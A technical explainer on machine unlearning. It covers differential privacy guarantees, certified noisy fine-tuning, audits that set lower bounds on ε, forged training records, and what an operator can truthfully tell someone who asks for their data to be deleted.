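Differential privacy removes the need for an unlearning step. The operator clips each sample's gradient during training and adds noise, so that the distribution of trained models would be almost the same if any one sample were left out. When someone withdraws, the model already satisfies the definition for that person.

The guarantee weakens quickly as more people withdraw. If training satisfies (ε, δ) for one sample, it satisfies only (kε, ke^(kε)δ) for k samples. To reach ε = 1 for 100 withdrawals, an operator must train with ε = 0.01 for each person, which takes far more noise. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Koloskova and colleagues, a model trained this way never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy within 50 passes, even with a much weaker target of ε = 50.

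### Certificates for larger networks

The noise in certified methods does more damage as networks grow, because the length of the noise vector increases with the square root of the number of weights. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to the small vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 further training steps didn't restore it.

They argue that a guarantee covering every possible starting point can't be both fast and accurate. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turns a well-trained model into a good certified model in T steps, and fails only 1 per cent of the time. If the guarantee holds for any two starting points with ε = 1, the same T steps from random weights can fail at most e times as often, or about 2.7 per cent of the time. Running those steps from random weights is training from scratch, so T can't be much smaller than the number of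 steps needed to retrain a good model. This may explain why the certified savings above are modest. The argument weakens at large ε, where the factor e^ε no longer limits the failure rate.

Dolgova and Stich therefore replaced the forced limit of 2C₀ with their estimate of the distance between the original and retrained weights. They also divided the weights into blocks and added noise to one block at a time. The noise per weight stays the same, but with four blocks each step disturbs the model half as much. At ε = 50, accuracy fell to 42 per cent during unlearning, then recovered to 90 per cent. The whole run took about a minute and a half.

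The certificate depends on a distance estimated from ten pairs of runs rather than derived from a proof. If the estimate is too low, the operator can recalculate ε for the finished model. Under the certificate's formulas, a true distance of twice the estimate would raise ε from 50 to about 140. Even the original guarantee is weak, because at ε = 50 the definition still allows an attacker who is almost always right. For the ResNet-18, ε was 165,000, and e^165,000 has more than 71,000 digits. That certificate is mathematically valid under its assumptions but does not protect a person who has withdrawn their data.

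### Testing a claimed value of ε

An auditor can sometimes prove that a procedure's ε isn't small, but can't prove that it is. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built such an audit using the same kind of likelihood comparison as U-LiRA. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 images and, in each run, trained on a random half of them together with the retain set. They then unlearned that half and used only the unlearned model to guess which images had been in that half. They made 3,000 guesses per run, skipping the images they were least sure about.

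This test can produce very large values of ε because the group is large. The chance of getting 60 per cent of 3,000 guesses right by luck is below e⁻⁶⁰. An unlearning procedure with parameter ε can raise that chance by a factor of at most e^(2ε), so an auditor who regularly did this well could conclude that ε is at least about 30. The guess about any one image would still be wrong 40 per cent of the time. A high ε for a large forget set therefore proves that the procedure misses the definition by a wide margin, but each person in the set may be only moderately exposed.

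The table gives lower bounds on ε at 95 per cent confidence. The text model was a small network trained on Shakespeare's plays, and the forget set consisted of the lines of 33 roles.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
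| Inverse-Hessian step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The ascent runs consisted of two passes of ascent, followed on CIFAR-100 by 48 passes of ordinary training on the retain set. Adding the ascent made almost no difference on images. On Shakespeare, the audit detected hardly anything after ascent, but its result of 0.17 is a lower bound, so the true value could be anywhere above that.

For noisy fine-tuning, the audit's lower bound on ε stayed near zero even when the operator targeted an ε as high as 100,000. The true ε may be far smaller than the proof guarantees, or the audit may be too weak to detect the difference. For simple convex models, which are easier to analyze, the audit's bound came much closer to the certified values. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did not test SSD.

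An outsider would find this audit difficult to carry out, because the auditor has to run both training and unlearning many times on chosen data, 50 times to calibrate the guesses and ten more to test them. A regulator could demand that access, but someone who can only query a finished model can't get it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also mention schemes in which users mark their own data with a backdoor and later check whether the backdoor still works, but they cite work showing that a dishonest operator can deceive users who rely on these schemes.

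### The same weights with and without a sample

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can verify unlearning by inspecting the weights, even with a full record of the training run. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. An operator who wants to avoid unlearning can therefore keep the model and rewrite the record, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. The operator replaces each batch that contains the withdrawn sample with another that leads to nearly the same step. The record then describes a plausible training run that never used the sample but ends at exactly the same weights.

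Large batches make forging easier because averages vary less. If v is the total variance of one sample's gradient and b is the batch size, the probability that a batch's average lies at least r from the overall mean is at most

v / (br²)

With v = 1 and r = 0.1, this is 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 and 1 per cent for batches of 10,000. Two batches that both lie within r of the mean are within 2r of each other, so one can replace the other. A verifier has to accept small discrepancies like this because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

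Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network trained on MNIST. For each step that used the withdrawn image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one that produced weights closest to those recorded. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining distance was about 0.000001. When they drew the batches from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance was still below 0.0001, which suggests that an operator could falsely claim never to have used most of the data.

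These results don't show that forging is a practical threat for large models. The network was small, and Thudi and colleagues call the results initial. They acknowledge that their attack wouldn't pass every verification scheme and expect attackers and verifiers to keep improving against each other. The theorem behind the attack also concerns very large batches and an operator who can keep collecting data.

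Forging may not save computation. The attack needs one gradient calculation for each batch it tries. With 60,000 images in batches of 1,000, honest retraining takes 60 steps per pass, and the withdrawn image appears in one of them. An operator who tries more than 60 substitutes for that step does more computation than retraining would require. The main benefit to the operator would be keeping the old model unchanged.

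A forged record also relies on hand-picked batches that random selection would almost never produce. After a removal request arrives, a verifier could therefore choose the random seed that determines the starting weights and the batches. The operator would then have to train the model again to produce a matching record. This makes forging much harder, but it works only for full retraining and takes as much computation as that retraining.

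Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that the only claim an operator can make that others could check is that it used a particular algorithm. This means a single model can't be certified by its distance from a retrained one. Their conclusion is consistent with the (ε, δ) definition, which already applies to algorithms. They accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, but add that someone still has to check that the operator used the certified method.

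### Proving which procedure the operator used

For that check, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques that let an operator prove that a given program ran on given data. The proof would establish which samples entered each step. But an operator could still find substitute batches first and then honestly run the program on them, and the proof wouldn't reveal a second copy of the withdrawn photograph in the retain set under another name. A verifier would therefore also need rules about where the data came from. Since ordinary users would lack the resources to check such a proof, Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator they trust could check it for them.

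*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) cites a paper in which Weng and colleagues set out to define a proof of unlearning and put it into practice.

A proof of this kind would help with SISA or noisy fine-tuning, because each has a mathematical guarantee that holds if the operator follows the procedure. For SSD, it could show that the operator computed the importance values correctly and shrank every weight above α = 10. For ascent, it could show how many steps the operator took and how large they were. In both cases, the person who asked for deletion still wouldn't know how much of the sample's influence was left.

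### What an operator can tell someone who asks for deletion

An operator who has used gradient ascent or SSD can truthfully say something like: "We have deleted your data from our training set and will not use it to train future models. We have also adjusted the current model to reduce your data's influence, but we cannot confirm that we have removed all of that influence." The operator can also state which method it used, when it used it, and the date of the next full retraining, which will produce a version without that influence. The authorities decide whether this satisfies the legal duty to erase.

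The operator can also report test results if it describes them accurately. For example, it can say "Our membership test did no better than chance on the samples we removed," which describes the result of one test. To claim that the model now behaves like a retrained one, the operator would need retrained models for comparison. It can't truthfully say that the data has been erased from the model, that the model is the same as if it had never seen the data, or that the removal satisfies any particular ε.

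If the sample is an ordinary photograph among thousands of similar ones, the operator can add that the model probably never depended much on it. This follows from the training data and would be just as true if the operator had left the model unchanged. The operator cannot say the same of a sample the model is likely to have memorised, such as a rare medical scan or a private telephone number, and should consider retraining in that case.

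Operators who expect removal requests can make retraining practical by planning for it before training starts. In Koloskova and colleagues' experiment with a frozen public network, only the small network on top had learned from the forget set. Retraining that part from scratch took two more passes than the certified method to reach 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, and it removed the forget set's influence exactly.
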